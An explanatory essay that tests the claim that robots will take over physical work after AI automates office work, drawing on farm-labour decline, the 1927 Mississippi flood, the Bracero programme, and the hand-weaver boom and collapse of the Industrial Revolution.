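# Whether robots would take over physical work after AI automates office work, and what the Industrial Revolution suggests

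## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some people argue that robots will take over physical work some time after AI has automated office work. They expect software to be able to do office work before machines can do manual work, so for a while the economy would have plenty of analysis and paperwork but too few people to build, repair, carry and care for others. The shortage would draw workers and money into physical work, and the money would eventually pay for robots. Supporters often point to the Industrial Revolution, the spread of powered machinery that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, and to the long decline of farm work. In both cases machines took over one kind of work, and people and capital moved to another.

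Cognitive work here means work that produces information or a decision, such as writing, analysis, programming and administration. A person can do most of it at a computer. Physical work means moving, making, repairing or caring for things or people in a particular place. The argument has five steps.

1. AI takes over cognitive tasks, and cognitive work becomes cheap.
2. Office workers lose their jobs.
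3. Physical work becomes the scarce part of the economy, the bottleneck that limits total output however plentiful everything else is.
4. People and investment move toward physical work.
5. Robots become worth building, and they take the physical work over.

An economic vacuum lies between the third and fifth steps, a gap that there is a strong incentive to fill with people or machines. Some of the steps could happen without the others. AI could take over many tasks without ending many jobs, and robots could arrive even if no accountants had retrained as plumbers.

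### How far the first step has gone

By late 2026 AI had taken over much cognitive work, but far from all of it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in Sana's mid-2026 podcast episode *Ethan Mollick* that models could work alone for several hours and that independent judges often rated the results as highly as an expert's. He said the limit on long programming tasks had risen in a year from about half an hour to between four and six hours. In August Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, wrote that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems had begun to prove long-open problems in mathematics. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) nonetheless judged current systems "not close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do the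 work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder had tried to automate their own job and failed. Both accounts predate the autumn and, if anything, understate what AI could do by December.

AI can take over tasks without ending jobs, and some people who had forecast mass job losses were backing away from that forecast even as AI took over more tasks. In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Newport reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now expected AI to replace large parts of jobs without eliminating them.

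### How much work is at stake

The usual measure of the office economy is a Covid-era estimate of how many jobs can be done from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, to exclude every occupation with a clear obstacle to home working, such as daily outdoor work or a heavy reliance on operating vehicles. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of all wages. The share of jobs was 76 percent in finance and insurance but 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. In Mexico and Turkey the national share is below 25 percent, so the same AI would cause a smaller initial shock there.

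Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound because they ruled out only the jobs that obviously can't be done from home. They counted nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. When they instead judged each occupation by hand, they found that 32 percent of jobs, accounting for 42 percent of wages, could be done from home.

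Matthew Barnett, in an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, counted tasks instead of jobs. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and spot-checked a small sample. He found that people could do about 34 percent of tasks remotely, which is close to the job-based estimate. But only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, or 18 percent counting only the top three. This is a problem for the second step of the argument. If AI did every remote task, roughly seven in eight occupations would still have an important task that needs a person on site. Employers might want fewer people in each of these occupations, so jobs could still disappear, but that is less certain than if AI could replace the whole occupation.

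Both counts measure where people can work, not what AI can do. They group surgeons with bricklayers because both have to work in person.

### Scarcity, substitution and the labour share

Whether physical work becomes the bottleneck depends on how easily an economy can use cheap cognitive work in its place. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match. Two brands of petrol have a very high one. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output. When σ is above 1, the plentiful input can increasingly replace the scarce one.

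Barnett uses the standard formula for this, in which R is the amount of remote work, N the amount of non-remote work and Y total output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

A stands for the general level of technology and α for the weight of remote work. Barnett's pessimistic case sets σ at 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and α at 0.34. If today's quantities are all 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As AI makes R very large, the first fraction approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 1/0.66, about one and a half times today's, no matter how many more digital workers are added. Only an increase in N can raise that ceiling. Barnett assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into other jobs, which raises N by about a quarter and the ceiling to about 1.9. That is roughly the doubling of GDP he reports for this case, and a fair part of it comes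 from people changing jobs.

Barnett himself thinks a σ well above 1 is more likely, mainly because output fell less than many economists had expected when a third of US workers began working from home in 2020. If he is right, the third step is doubtful, because physical work would still be useful but would not limit output.

The labour share is the percentage of national income that people receive as wages. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. The labour share can fall while wages rise. If income doubles from 100 to 200 and the labour share drops from 60 percent to 40, workers' total pay still rises from 60 to 80. In theory, the labour share can also fall to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) contains a worked example based on the observation, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that perception and movement are harder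 to automate than reasoning. In the example, computing power grows by about 20 percent a year. Automating the cognitive task takes ten times the starting amount of computing power, which is reached after about 11.5 years. Automating the physical task takes a hundred million times the starting amount, which is reached after about 92 years. For the eighty years in between, the labour share stays near one half because production still depends on people to do the physical task, and then it falls to zero.

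The eighty years depend on the growth rate. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu write that AI researchers point to computing power doubling every six months. At that rate, the two dates in the same example become less than two years and about thirteen years. We can't tell from the model whether to expect a vacuum that lasts a decade or one that outlasts a working life.

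### Three ways to fill the vacuum

"Filling the vacuum" can mean that displaced people take physical jobs. The research group Forethought expects something like this to come first. In its *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the first phase is AI-directed human labour, in which workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches the job and gives each of them specific advice. Forethought puts this phase before robot factories because it requires progress only in cognitive AI. To assess this claim, we need evidence on whether laid-off office workers move into such jobs (which economists call reallocation), how long it takes them and what they earn afterwards, rather than evidence on what robots can do.

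It can also mean that displaced people build and run the robots. Binder expects a boom of this kind in the early years, when investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and factories would temporarily employ "plausibly more human workers, not fewer." People would also do whatever the machines could not. Binder estimates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers for that task. The strength of this version depends on how many people robot factories would employ, for how long, and whether displaced office workers could do those jobs.

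If robots do the work instead of the displaced people, the movement of workers in step four hardly matters. The outcome then depends on whether a general-purpose robot, one that can switch between many physical tasks without new engineering for each, can do the job for less than a person's wage, and on how quickly factories can build such robots.

Forethought expects autonomous robot factories to replace AI-directed human labour once people are working about as efficiently as they can and demand for physical labour keeps rising. The fifth step is a case of what economists call induced mechanisation, the adoption of machines because labour has become scarce or expensive. But if office workers move into physical jobs in large numbers, labour there becomes less scarce. In Körding and Marinescu's model, wages can first rise and then fall for this reason. A robot that saves a lower wage is a worse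 investment, so a smooth fourth step could delay the fifth. The shortage of physical labour could also go unfilled, leaving roofs leaking and old people waiting for care even though services such as legal advice are excellent.

### Who argues what

Binder makes the most direct case for the last step, without relying on history. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job must already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job, and so can run a machine. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so adequate machines have existed for decades without cheap intelligence to control them. In a longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Binder sorts the tasks in the heavy industries that a self-expanding robot economy would need. More than half either become unnecessary or could go to a remote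 worker. Of all the tasks, 6 percent consist of operating machines such as cranes, 8 percent consist of looking and measuring, and 33 percent need movement and dexterity.

Binder and Forethought call what follows an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical output once robots can build the factories that make more robots. The argument is weakest at its starting condition. Binder starts from an AI that can do essentially all remote work, but step one of the chain requires much less. An AI that took over most office work but remained poor at spatial reasoning would set off steps one to three and leave step five unsupported. Robots are at an earlier stage than office software, though the gap is narrowing. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects many trials this year of language models controlling robots directly.

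Mollick's claim is more modest. Smith (2026), in *Ethan Mollick*, quotes a social media post from March in which Mollick accepted that AI will transform white-collar work but added that "the physical economy is where previous Industrial Revolutions have occurred". He left open whether robotics really is different this time, so the post is a reason to watch robots closely but not a forecast.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, draws a less comforting conclusion from the same history. According to an account by UVA Darden, the university's business school, he told the mathematician Ken Ono on a podcast that the Industrial Revolution automated brawn and so made brains scarce, which is why economists spent decades telling people to get an education. Automating thought, he argued, would reverse this and make physical work more valuable, which would create "massive economic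 incentives" to improve robots. Korinek therefore endorses the third step and much of the fifth, but doubts the old reassurance that new jobs always turn up.

The blogger Kevin Drum was blunter about that reassurance. He had already rejected the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution*, and in Mother Jones' *The Robots Are Coming! But Not For a While* (2018) he complained that the optimists were generalising from a single case. His other objection, which he repeated in Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, is that steam engines and looms created new jobs because they replaced muscle and still needed people with brains to run them. A machine that also replaces the brain would not create jobs in that way. In 2018 Drum was mocking the idea that redundant truck drivers would become Silicon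 Valley engineers. The five-step chain instead moves office workers into jobs like truck driving, but his objection would apply to those jobs too once trucks drive themselves.

Neither Korinek nor Drum doubts that robots will come. They object to using the Industrial Revolution as proof that displaced people will be all right. The same history might still be good evidence on the narrower question of whether labour shortages lead to mechanisation, and the decline of farm work is the precedent to examine for that.

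## What happened to farm workers, horses and farm machines

In 1800 about three in four American workers farmed. By 2000 only 2.5 percent did, and farming's share of national output had dropped from more than half to less than 1 percent. Britain's move out of farming started earlier. Fewer than half of its workers farmed in 1800, and by 1891 the share had fallen to a tenth, a level the United States did not reach until 1955. These figures come from *Structural Change out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2009), which covers 13 countries, some from the early nineteenth century.

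On average, the farm share of employment in these countries fell each year by about 1.8 percent of its previous level. At that rate, it takes about sixty years for the share to fall from 60 percent to 20 percent. The decline was faster in countries where it started later. In South Korea, the share fell by nearly 1.3 percentage points a year between 1965 and 2005. Once the share began to fall, it almost never rose again. The only exception in the United States was during the Great Depression.

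Sixty years is longer than a working life, so a sector can shrink over that time without many people changing jobs, as farmers retire and their children take other work. Employment shares don't show how much of the decline happened this way, so they are poor evidence on how a 45-year-old accountant would cope with a sudden loss of work.

### Why farming shrank

As people get richer, they spend more on food, but their food spending grows more slowly than their income. Economists call this Engel's law, after the nineteenth-century German statistician Ernst Engel. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers farm, each farmer's output doubles, and people eat 20 percent more because their incomes have risen. The country then needs only 36 farmers, and the other 24 need other work.

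Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke write this into their model through a formula for how much satisfaction a household gets from what it consumes:

U = α ln(c_A − γ) + ln(c_M + μ)

Here c_A is food, c_M is everything else, and α is the weight households give to food. The minimum amount of food a household needs is γ. Poor households spend most of their income reaching this minimum, and that share falls as they get richer. What households provide for themselves, such as washing clothes by hand, is μ. Poor households make do with this, and buy washing machines as they get richer.

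In the model, better farming moves nobody off the land if γ is zero, because people would spend their gains on more food. Better factories move nobody if μ is zero. Farming therefore shrank both because technology improved and because people wanted only a little more food as farming improved. Similarly, offices will empty as farms did only if people and firms want just a little more analysis and paperwork when it becomes nearly free.

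### Pushed out or pulled away

Economists disagree about which improvement moved the most workers off farms. In the "labour push" account, better farming left farms with more people than they needed, while in the "labour pull" account, better technology in towns raised wages there and drew people off the land. It is hard to tell the two apart because in both cases farm employment and farming's share of output fall, and wages rise in both town and country.

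Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke use prices to tell whether better manufacturing pulled workers off farms or better farming pushed them off. If manufacturing improves faster than farming, manufactured goods become cheaper relative to food, so a fall in their relative price is a clear sign of pull. If farming improves much faster, manufactured goods become more expensive relative to food. A large rise in their relative price therefore points to push, but a small rise could mean either, because even when both sectors improve equally, people spend most of their new income on manufactured goods and bid up the price.

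In the United States, the relative price of manufactured goods fell steadily until 1918, fluctuated until the end of the Second World War, and then rose. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke checked their method against US productivity records, which are among the few that cover such a long period. From 1820 to 1948, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than on farms. From 1948 to 2002, as tractors and hybrid corn spread, it grew faster on farms, at 1.7 percent a year against 1.4 percent elsewhere. These records are consistent with the price changes. In the published version of their paper (2011), which covers 12 countries, they conclude that the pull of better industrial technology dominated until 1920 and the push from better farm technology dominated after 1960. They also conclude that pull mattered more in countries at an early stage of the shift.

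The method is least informative about Britain, the country people usually have in mind. The relative price of manufactures there rose by about 0.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1900, which is an ambiguous result under this method. The model also assumes that a country grows its own food. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke defend this by noting that even the United States, the main grain exporter of the late nineteenth century, sold less than a tenth of its harvest abroad. This defence is weaker for Britain, which by then imported much of its grain.

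Office workers whom AI displaces would be in the position of American farm workers after 1945, when rising productivity in their own industry pushed them out. The model doesn't show how such people fared, because it assumes that anyone can change sectors freely. It does show that for a long time most people left farming because they had better options elsewhere. How farmers responded to losing those workers bears more directly on robots.

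Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti found in *Business Cycle During Structural Change* that in countries with large, shrinking farm sectors, farm employment falls during booms while output per farm worker rises relative to other sectors. This fits the idea that machines replaced workers who had left. But booms also change other things, including how easily farmers can borrow to buy tractors, so a better test needs an event that removed workers for reasons unrelated to machinery.

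### When the workers left first

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters in the region grew cotton with black labourers and sharecroppers, tenants who paid their rent with part of the crop. The planters kept these workers through violence, restrictive laws and promises to protect them from other white people's violence. Machines could already do part of the work before the harvest, but planters hardly used them.

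The flood broke this arrangement. The Red Cross ran refugee camps that held 45 percent of the black population of the flooded parts of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, but local planters effectively controlled the camps. Guards forced people to work on the levees and beat some who tried to leave. Many families, already away from home and with no reason left to trust the planters, went on to Chicago and other northern cities.

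In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) used the 1927 flood as a natural experiment. They measured how much of each of 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee had flooded, and followed the counties from 1900 to 1970. They compared counties in the same state that had similar histories before the flood, and a stricter version of the test also adjusted for terrain, soil, location and distance from the river.

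By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent further in a fully flooded county than in a dry one, and the gap persisted. Machinery changed more slowly, and in 1930 the flooded counties had done little more than replace the equipment they had lost. By 1940 their farm machinery was worth about 46 percent more, on the stricter test, than if they had followed the dry counties, and by 1970 it was worth more than twice as much. Their farms had also grown to about double the size. Tractors were still scarce at first, and the estimate for 1940 is only about four extra tractors per hundred farms.

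Two checks support the link between the missing workers and the machines. Hornbeck and Naidu repeated the comparison for counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no similar change. They also found that the gap between the flooded counties and the others widened for decades. If planters had simply been replacing ruined equipment with newer models, the flooded counties would have jumped ahead at once and the others would have caught up as their own equipment wore out.

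The planters lost mainly cheap labour. The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white people moved in as black people left, but white workers were presumably harder to keep at the old wage. The planters had not overlooked a profitable chance to mechanise before the flood, since land values did not jump afterwards and profits did not rise at the Delta & Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations. The company did not adopt tractors until the Second World War, partly because the public disapproved of the unemployment they would cause. Planters bought machines because they had lost the cheap labour they had fought to keep.

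At least in the first years, the machines were also already on sale. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to have encouraged anyone to invent new ones, and mechanical cotton pickers spread only later. This limits what we can learn about robots from the flood. It is good evidence that employers who lose cheap workers will adopt existing machines, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of workers will lead to the invention of new ones.

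The second experiment began at the end of 1964, when the US government ended the Bracero programme, under which Mexican men worked on American farms on temporary contracts. The government hoped that farm workers already in the country would get more work and better pay. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) examines the effects of excluding almost half a million workers. It compares changes in farm wages and employment between states that had relied heavily on braceros and states that had relied on them less.

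If farmers had kept growing the same crops in the same way, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. Clemens and colleagues could rule out a rise as large as this reasoning predicts. They also detected no effect on wages or employment, but this finding is less firm because an effect could have gone undetected. Farmers had adopted methods that needed less labour and had changed what they grew.

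This is a problem for the five-step argument, which relies on high wages in physical work to attract displaced office workers and make robots worth buying. On American farms in the 1960s, a sudden shortage of workers led farmers to adopt machines, but pay rose little. When a machine is already available, its cost limits how far wages can rise, so they may never get high enough to attract office workers. Some farmers also gave up the crops that had caused the shortage, which reduced it without new workers or machines.

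### When the machine came first

Until the end of the eighteenth century, English farm workers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from the stalk. This was the main source of work in the countryside in winter. Threshing machines driven by horses or water spread from the time of the Napoleonic Wars, according to a policy brief by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). A machine could finish in weeks a job that had kept labourers busy for months.

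Rural England had 3,000 riots between the summer of 1830 and the summer of 1832, by far the largest outbreak of unrest there since 1700. Labourers burned farmhouses and sent threatening letters signed with the made-up name Captain Swing. Above all, they smashed threshing machines, according to Conversable Economist's account of the same brief.

That doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers might have bought threshers in places that were already troubled, perhaps to avoid dealing with angry workers. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) addresses this problem by comparing parishes with different soil. Threshers mostly handled wheat, which grows well in heavy soil, so parishes with heavy soil had more reason to use them. As long as heavy soil gave labourers no other reason to riot, the machines caused any extra rioting in those parishes. On this test,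 threshing machines were an important cause of the unrest.

Threshing machines caused less rioting where other work was available, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made workers poor. The machines didn't eliminate the occupation of farm labourer, because farms still needed labourers at harvest. A count of jobs taken in August would therefore have shown little sign of a problem, even though a family with no income from December to March was in serious trouble. AI could do similar damage without eliminating a job if it took over the part that earns most of the wage.

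Rioters may also have slowed the spread of the machines. In an earlier version of the paper, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. This is weaker evidence than the soil test, since these areas may have been falling behind anyway. But if the riots did cause the slowdown, the people who lose work in the second step of the argument could delay the fifth, regardless of the economics of robots.

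### The working horse

Pessimists about AI often compare people with horses. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who pointed out that the number of working horses in England peaked only in 1901, at 3.25 million. By then railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove factory machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled barges and moved goods over short distances. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark explained that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, "but that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

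The economist and blogger Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people will avoid the fate of horses, and gives three reasons in *What About The Horses?* (2025). The first is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not a perfect substitute for people. In Tabarrok's sense, a perfect substitute replaces people at the same rate in every task. An AI worth a thousand programmers but only two economists does not, so people remain comparatively good at some tasks. As a benchmark, Tabarrok cites estimates that the elasticity of substitution between workers with more and less education is just under 2, whereas perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity.

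Clark's account of the horse undermines Tabarrok's expectation that comparative advantage will protect people. Nineteenth-century engines were far better than horses at hauling coal between cities but useless for delivering it to a house. Railways took over the long journeys and horses kept the short ones, and the number of working horses was still at its peak some seventy years after the first passenger lines opened. Their comparative advantage lasted until someone built a small enough engine. The equivalent for people would be a robot that is good at the physical jobs AI has not yet automated.

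Tabarrok accepts much of this. In the same essay, he says that one thing that would make his argument fail is massive progress in robotics while AI's raw intelligence stalls. That would close the gap between what machines and people are good at without producing the rapid growth that might otherwise raise wages. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. In the five-step argument, though, progress in robotics is the expected ending, so the first reason explains why people might do well before robots arrive but can't show that they will be safe afterwards.

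His second reason is that people can use new technology and horses can't. A farmer who drives a tractor produces far more than one with a plough, which is why farmers can earn a good living although food is cheap. A horse can't drive a tractor. This is a real difference, and the farm record supports it for those who stayed. But how well it protects people depends on a race between two kinds of technology, which a small model can describe:

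Y = A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

The first term is what people produce with equipment K_h, and the second is what fully automatic machines K_r produce on their own. L is the number of workers, and A_h and A_r measure how productive the two methods are. The exponent α is labour's weight in the first method, usually about two thirds. When automatic machines improve, investors move money out of equipment for people until both investments earn the same return. The wage is then proportional to A_h^(1/α) divided by A_r^((1−α)/α).

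With α at two thirds, the wage holds steady only if the technology that people use improves at least a third as fast as automatic technology. If automatic machines improve by 10 percent a year, human-operated ones have to improve by about 3.3 percent. If they improve by only 2 percent, the wage falls by about 2 percent a year and halves in roughly 35 years. The model is harsh because it treats the output of robots and of people as the same good, which conflicts with Tabarrok's first reason. Still, it shows that being able to use tools isn't enough to maintain wages if those tools improve too slowly compared with machines that don't need a user.

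The third reason is that people own the AIs and will spend the gains on things that people make. When engines made food and transport cheap, people did not spend the savings on services from horses. But they do pay for waiters and nurses, and Tabarrok expects some of them to keep paying extra for handmade goods. This might protect wages in some jobs, but not everyone owns a share of the AIs. A carter who owned a horse could sell it and buy a lorry. A laid-off clerk who owns no shares in an AI company is in a position closer to the horse's, because the clerk depends on what the owners choose to buy.

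Tabarrok also leaves out that workers, unlike horses, can resist being replaced, whether by violence, threats or voting. English labourers had no vote in 1830, but they could still make threshing machines expensive to own by burning down farmhouses and sending threatening letters.

### Leaving a sector and arriving in one

Supporters of the five-step argument cite the decline of farming as a precedent, but farming was the sector that people left. In the flood counties and on the farms that lost their braceros, employers adopted machines or found other ways to manage after the workers had gone. The two cases, a natural disaster in the segregated South and an act of immigration policy, differ in almost every other respect, so their shared result is more likely to be general.

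The argument depends on robots taking over in the sector that displaced office workers are joining. Evidence from farming supports the worry that these newcomers would delay the takeover. Before the 1927 flood, planters in the cotton counties had plenty of workers with few other choices, and they went years without buying useful machines. If many former office workers competed for jobs on building sites and in care homes, employers there would be closer to the planters' position before the flood than after it.

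Robots could still come quickly if demand for physical work grew faster than people moved into it, so that wages kept rising even as newcomers arrived. We can't judge from farming how likely that is, because demand for food grew slowly throughout. Textiles in the early Industrial Revolution are a better comparison, because demand was growing fast and the industry was rapidly adding both workers and machines.

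## Textile workers and wages in the Industrial Revolution

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps: spinning raw fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. British factories spun by machine from the 1770s, but hand weavers still made about 90 percent of the country's cotton cloth in 1820. For roughly half a century, spinning was fast and cheap while weaving still needed a person at every loom. This is the closest precedent for an economy in which AI does the office work and people still do the physical work.

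### How spinning work disappeared

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 around 1795. These figures come from *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

Spinning was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. The historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, were spinning around 1770. Nearly all of them were women and children, who worked at home and relied on spinning most in the months when farms had no work for them. In 1851, less than 1 percent of the population held factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

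Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work at different dates. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey about poverty in 1834, about a third reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Schneider also matched places in this survey with places the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. Young had found spinning in more than 40 percent of them and little or irregular work in only one. In 1834, none of them reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

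We can't tell exactly how many women the spinning machines put out of work, because farms also needed fewer women in these years. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, so the evidence is good that the damage was widespread and lasted into the 1830s. It took time to appear, and another survey, in 1797, had found only a handful of places with little work, partly because machines replaced cotton spinners before wool and flax spinners.

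Factory spinning paid about twice as much in the 1790s as hand spinning had paid on average over the century. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) explains why few hand spinners could take these jobs. Women had spun in cottages all over the country, but the first mills stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a family that moved there could lose the husband's wage. Some owners stopped recruiting families and used orphans from the poorhouse instead.

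### The boom and collapse in hand weaving

Cheap yarn was of no use until someone wove it, so merchants needed many more weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, put together these estimates for Britain:

| Year | Hand weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
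| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Weavers' pay rose with demand. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average nearly twice what they would have earned at that ratio. Weaving, the newly scarce step, paid well and drew people in, as the five-step argument predicts for physical work.

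According to Acemoglu and Johnson, some of the new weavers were former spinners, because weaving was easy to learn and a family could do it at home with little equipment. But the extra work went mainly to men in the northern textile districts, so a woman in Suffolk who had lost her spinning work gained little from high wages in Lancashire.

After the boom, hand weavers' weekly wages fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated the weight of four basic foods that a weaver's weekly pay could buy, and the average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Weavers had reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they were working six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day.

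Hand weavers' pay fell before power looms were common, which doesn't fit well with Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the looms were the main cause of its collapse. Average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Factory pay hardly changed, so nearly all of the loss fell on hand weavers, at a time when power looms made only a few percent of the cloth. Over the same years, tens of thousands more people took up hand weaving. These newcomers probably pushed down pay before the machines did, though war and swings in trade may also have contributed. If newcomers did lower pay, a shortage of physical workers may not keep wages high until robots arrive. Wages could fall much earlier in any physical job that displaced office workers can learn quickly.

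Hand weavers stayed in the trade even after factory workers were earning more. The historian David Landes thought they were too proud of their independence to accept factory discipline. That may be part of it, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that they had few other jobs to go to. No other industry was booming, and power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, many of them women and children.

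Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes the summary of a study of English bootmaking, based on census records from 1851 to 1911. Mechanisation eliminated 152,000 craft jobs and created 144,000 new ones. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. In weaving, by contrast, newcomers were still arriving when pay began to fall.

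### Why cheaper cloth meant more weavers

Over the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew (James Bessen, article for the IMF, 2015). Because each yard took less labour, competing mills could sell it for less. People then bought so much more cloth that the mills needed more weavers. If a yard takes one-fiftieth of the labour, sales have to grow more than fiftyfold for weaving jobs to increase.

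In a later paper, Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, gives the condition for it. Let A be the amount of cloth a worker makes in an hour, w the hourly wage, and D(p) the amount of cloth people buy at price p. With competition, the price equals the labour cost, so p = w/A. The number of hours of work needed is

L = D(p)/A

An increase in A lowers the price, which raises D, but it also raises the number the formula divides by. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For small changes, a 1 percent rise in productivity changes employment by (ε − 1) percent, so employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

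Bessen estimated that the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810. At that value, a 1 percent rise in productivity adds about 1.1 percent to employment. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth. By 1995 the elasticity had fallen to 0.02, so almost every gain in productivity reduced employment.

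Bessen explains the fall in textile employment by the uses people have for cloth. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only what it needs most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, it buys a second set and then curtains. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, a further price cut hardly increases sales. American textile employment peaked nearly a century before employment in car manufacturing. Weaving mills had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the later losses.

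It's harder to say whether Britain ended up with more weavers, because the factory jobs replaced hand-weaving jobs. In the early mills, one weaver and an assistant ran two power looms. At that rate, the 400,000 looms of 1860 needed about 200,000 weavers, plus assistants. Cheap cloth may therefore have created about as many weaving jobs as hand weavers lost, but forty years after the number of hand weavers peaked and largely for different people.

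As with farm work, the effect on office jobs depends on how much more of the work people buy once it is cheap. Bessen points out that paralegal employment grew as software took over searching legal documents. But if AI does all of the work, there is no demand for workers, however much of the product people buy. Full automation had been rare when Bessen wrote. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation.

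### Did high wages bring the machines?

Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because it was profitable there. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* summarises his argument that labour was expensive in Britain while energy and capital were cheap, so employers had good reason to buy machines that burned coal and saved labour. The same machines would have lost money in countries with low wages.

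The power loom is his most detailed example. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, began working on one in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable loom. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. His loom averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over a working day, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. But it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, and factories paid the women who ran it less than a hand weaver earned. A dressing machine, which stiffened the yarn with flour paste before weaving, let one weaver run two looms.

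Allen calculated what a standard 29-yard piece of cloth would have cost on looms of different speeds. Hand-woven cloth sold for about 300 pence a piece in 1800–1817. Without a dressing machine, Horrocks' loom would have made it for 320 pence, at a loss. With a dressing machine, a loom could break even at 33 passes a minute, just below the speed Horrocks had reached. Allen also calculated that if weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have cost 245 pence. A power loom with a dressing machine would then have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed inventors reached only around 1820.

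High pay therefore made the power loom profitable nearly twenty years earlier. Allen also suggests that without the weavers' boom the loom might never have been invented, because nobody would have paid for the extra years of development. That is a guess about investors and doesn't follow from the cost figures.

Cheap coal mattered very little in this case. Coal cost about 3 pence per piece of cloth, so doubling its price would have added only another 3 pence, while the weavers' high pay added 55 pence to the price of hand-woven cloth. The wages a robot saves could likewise matter far more than the cost of its electricity.

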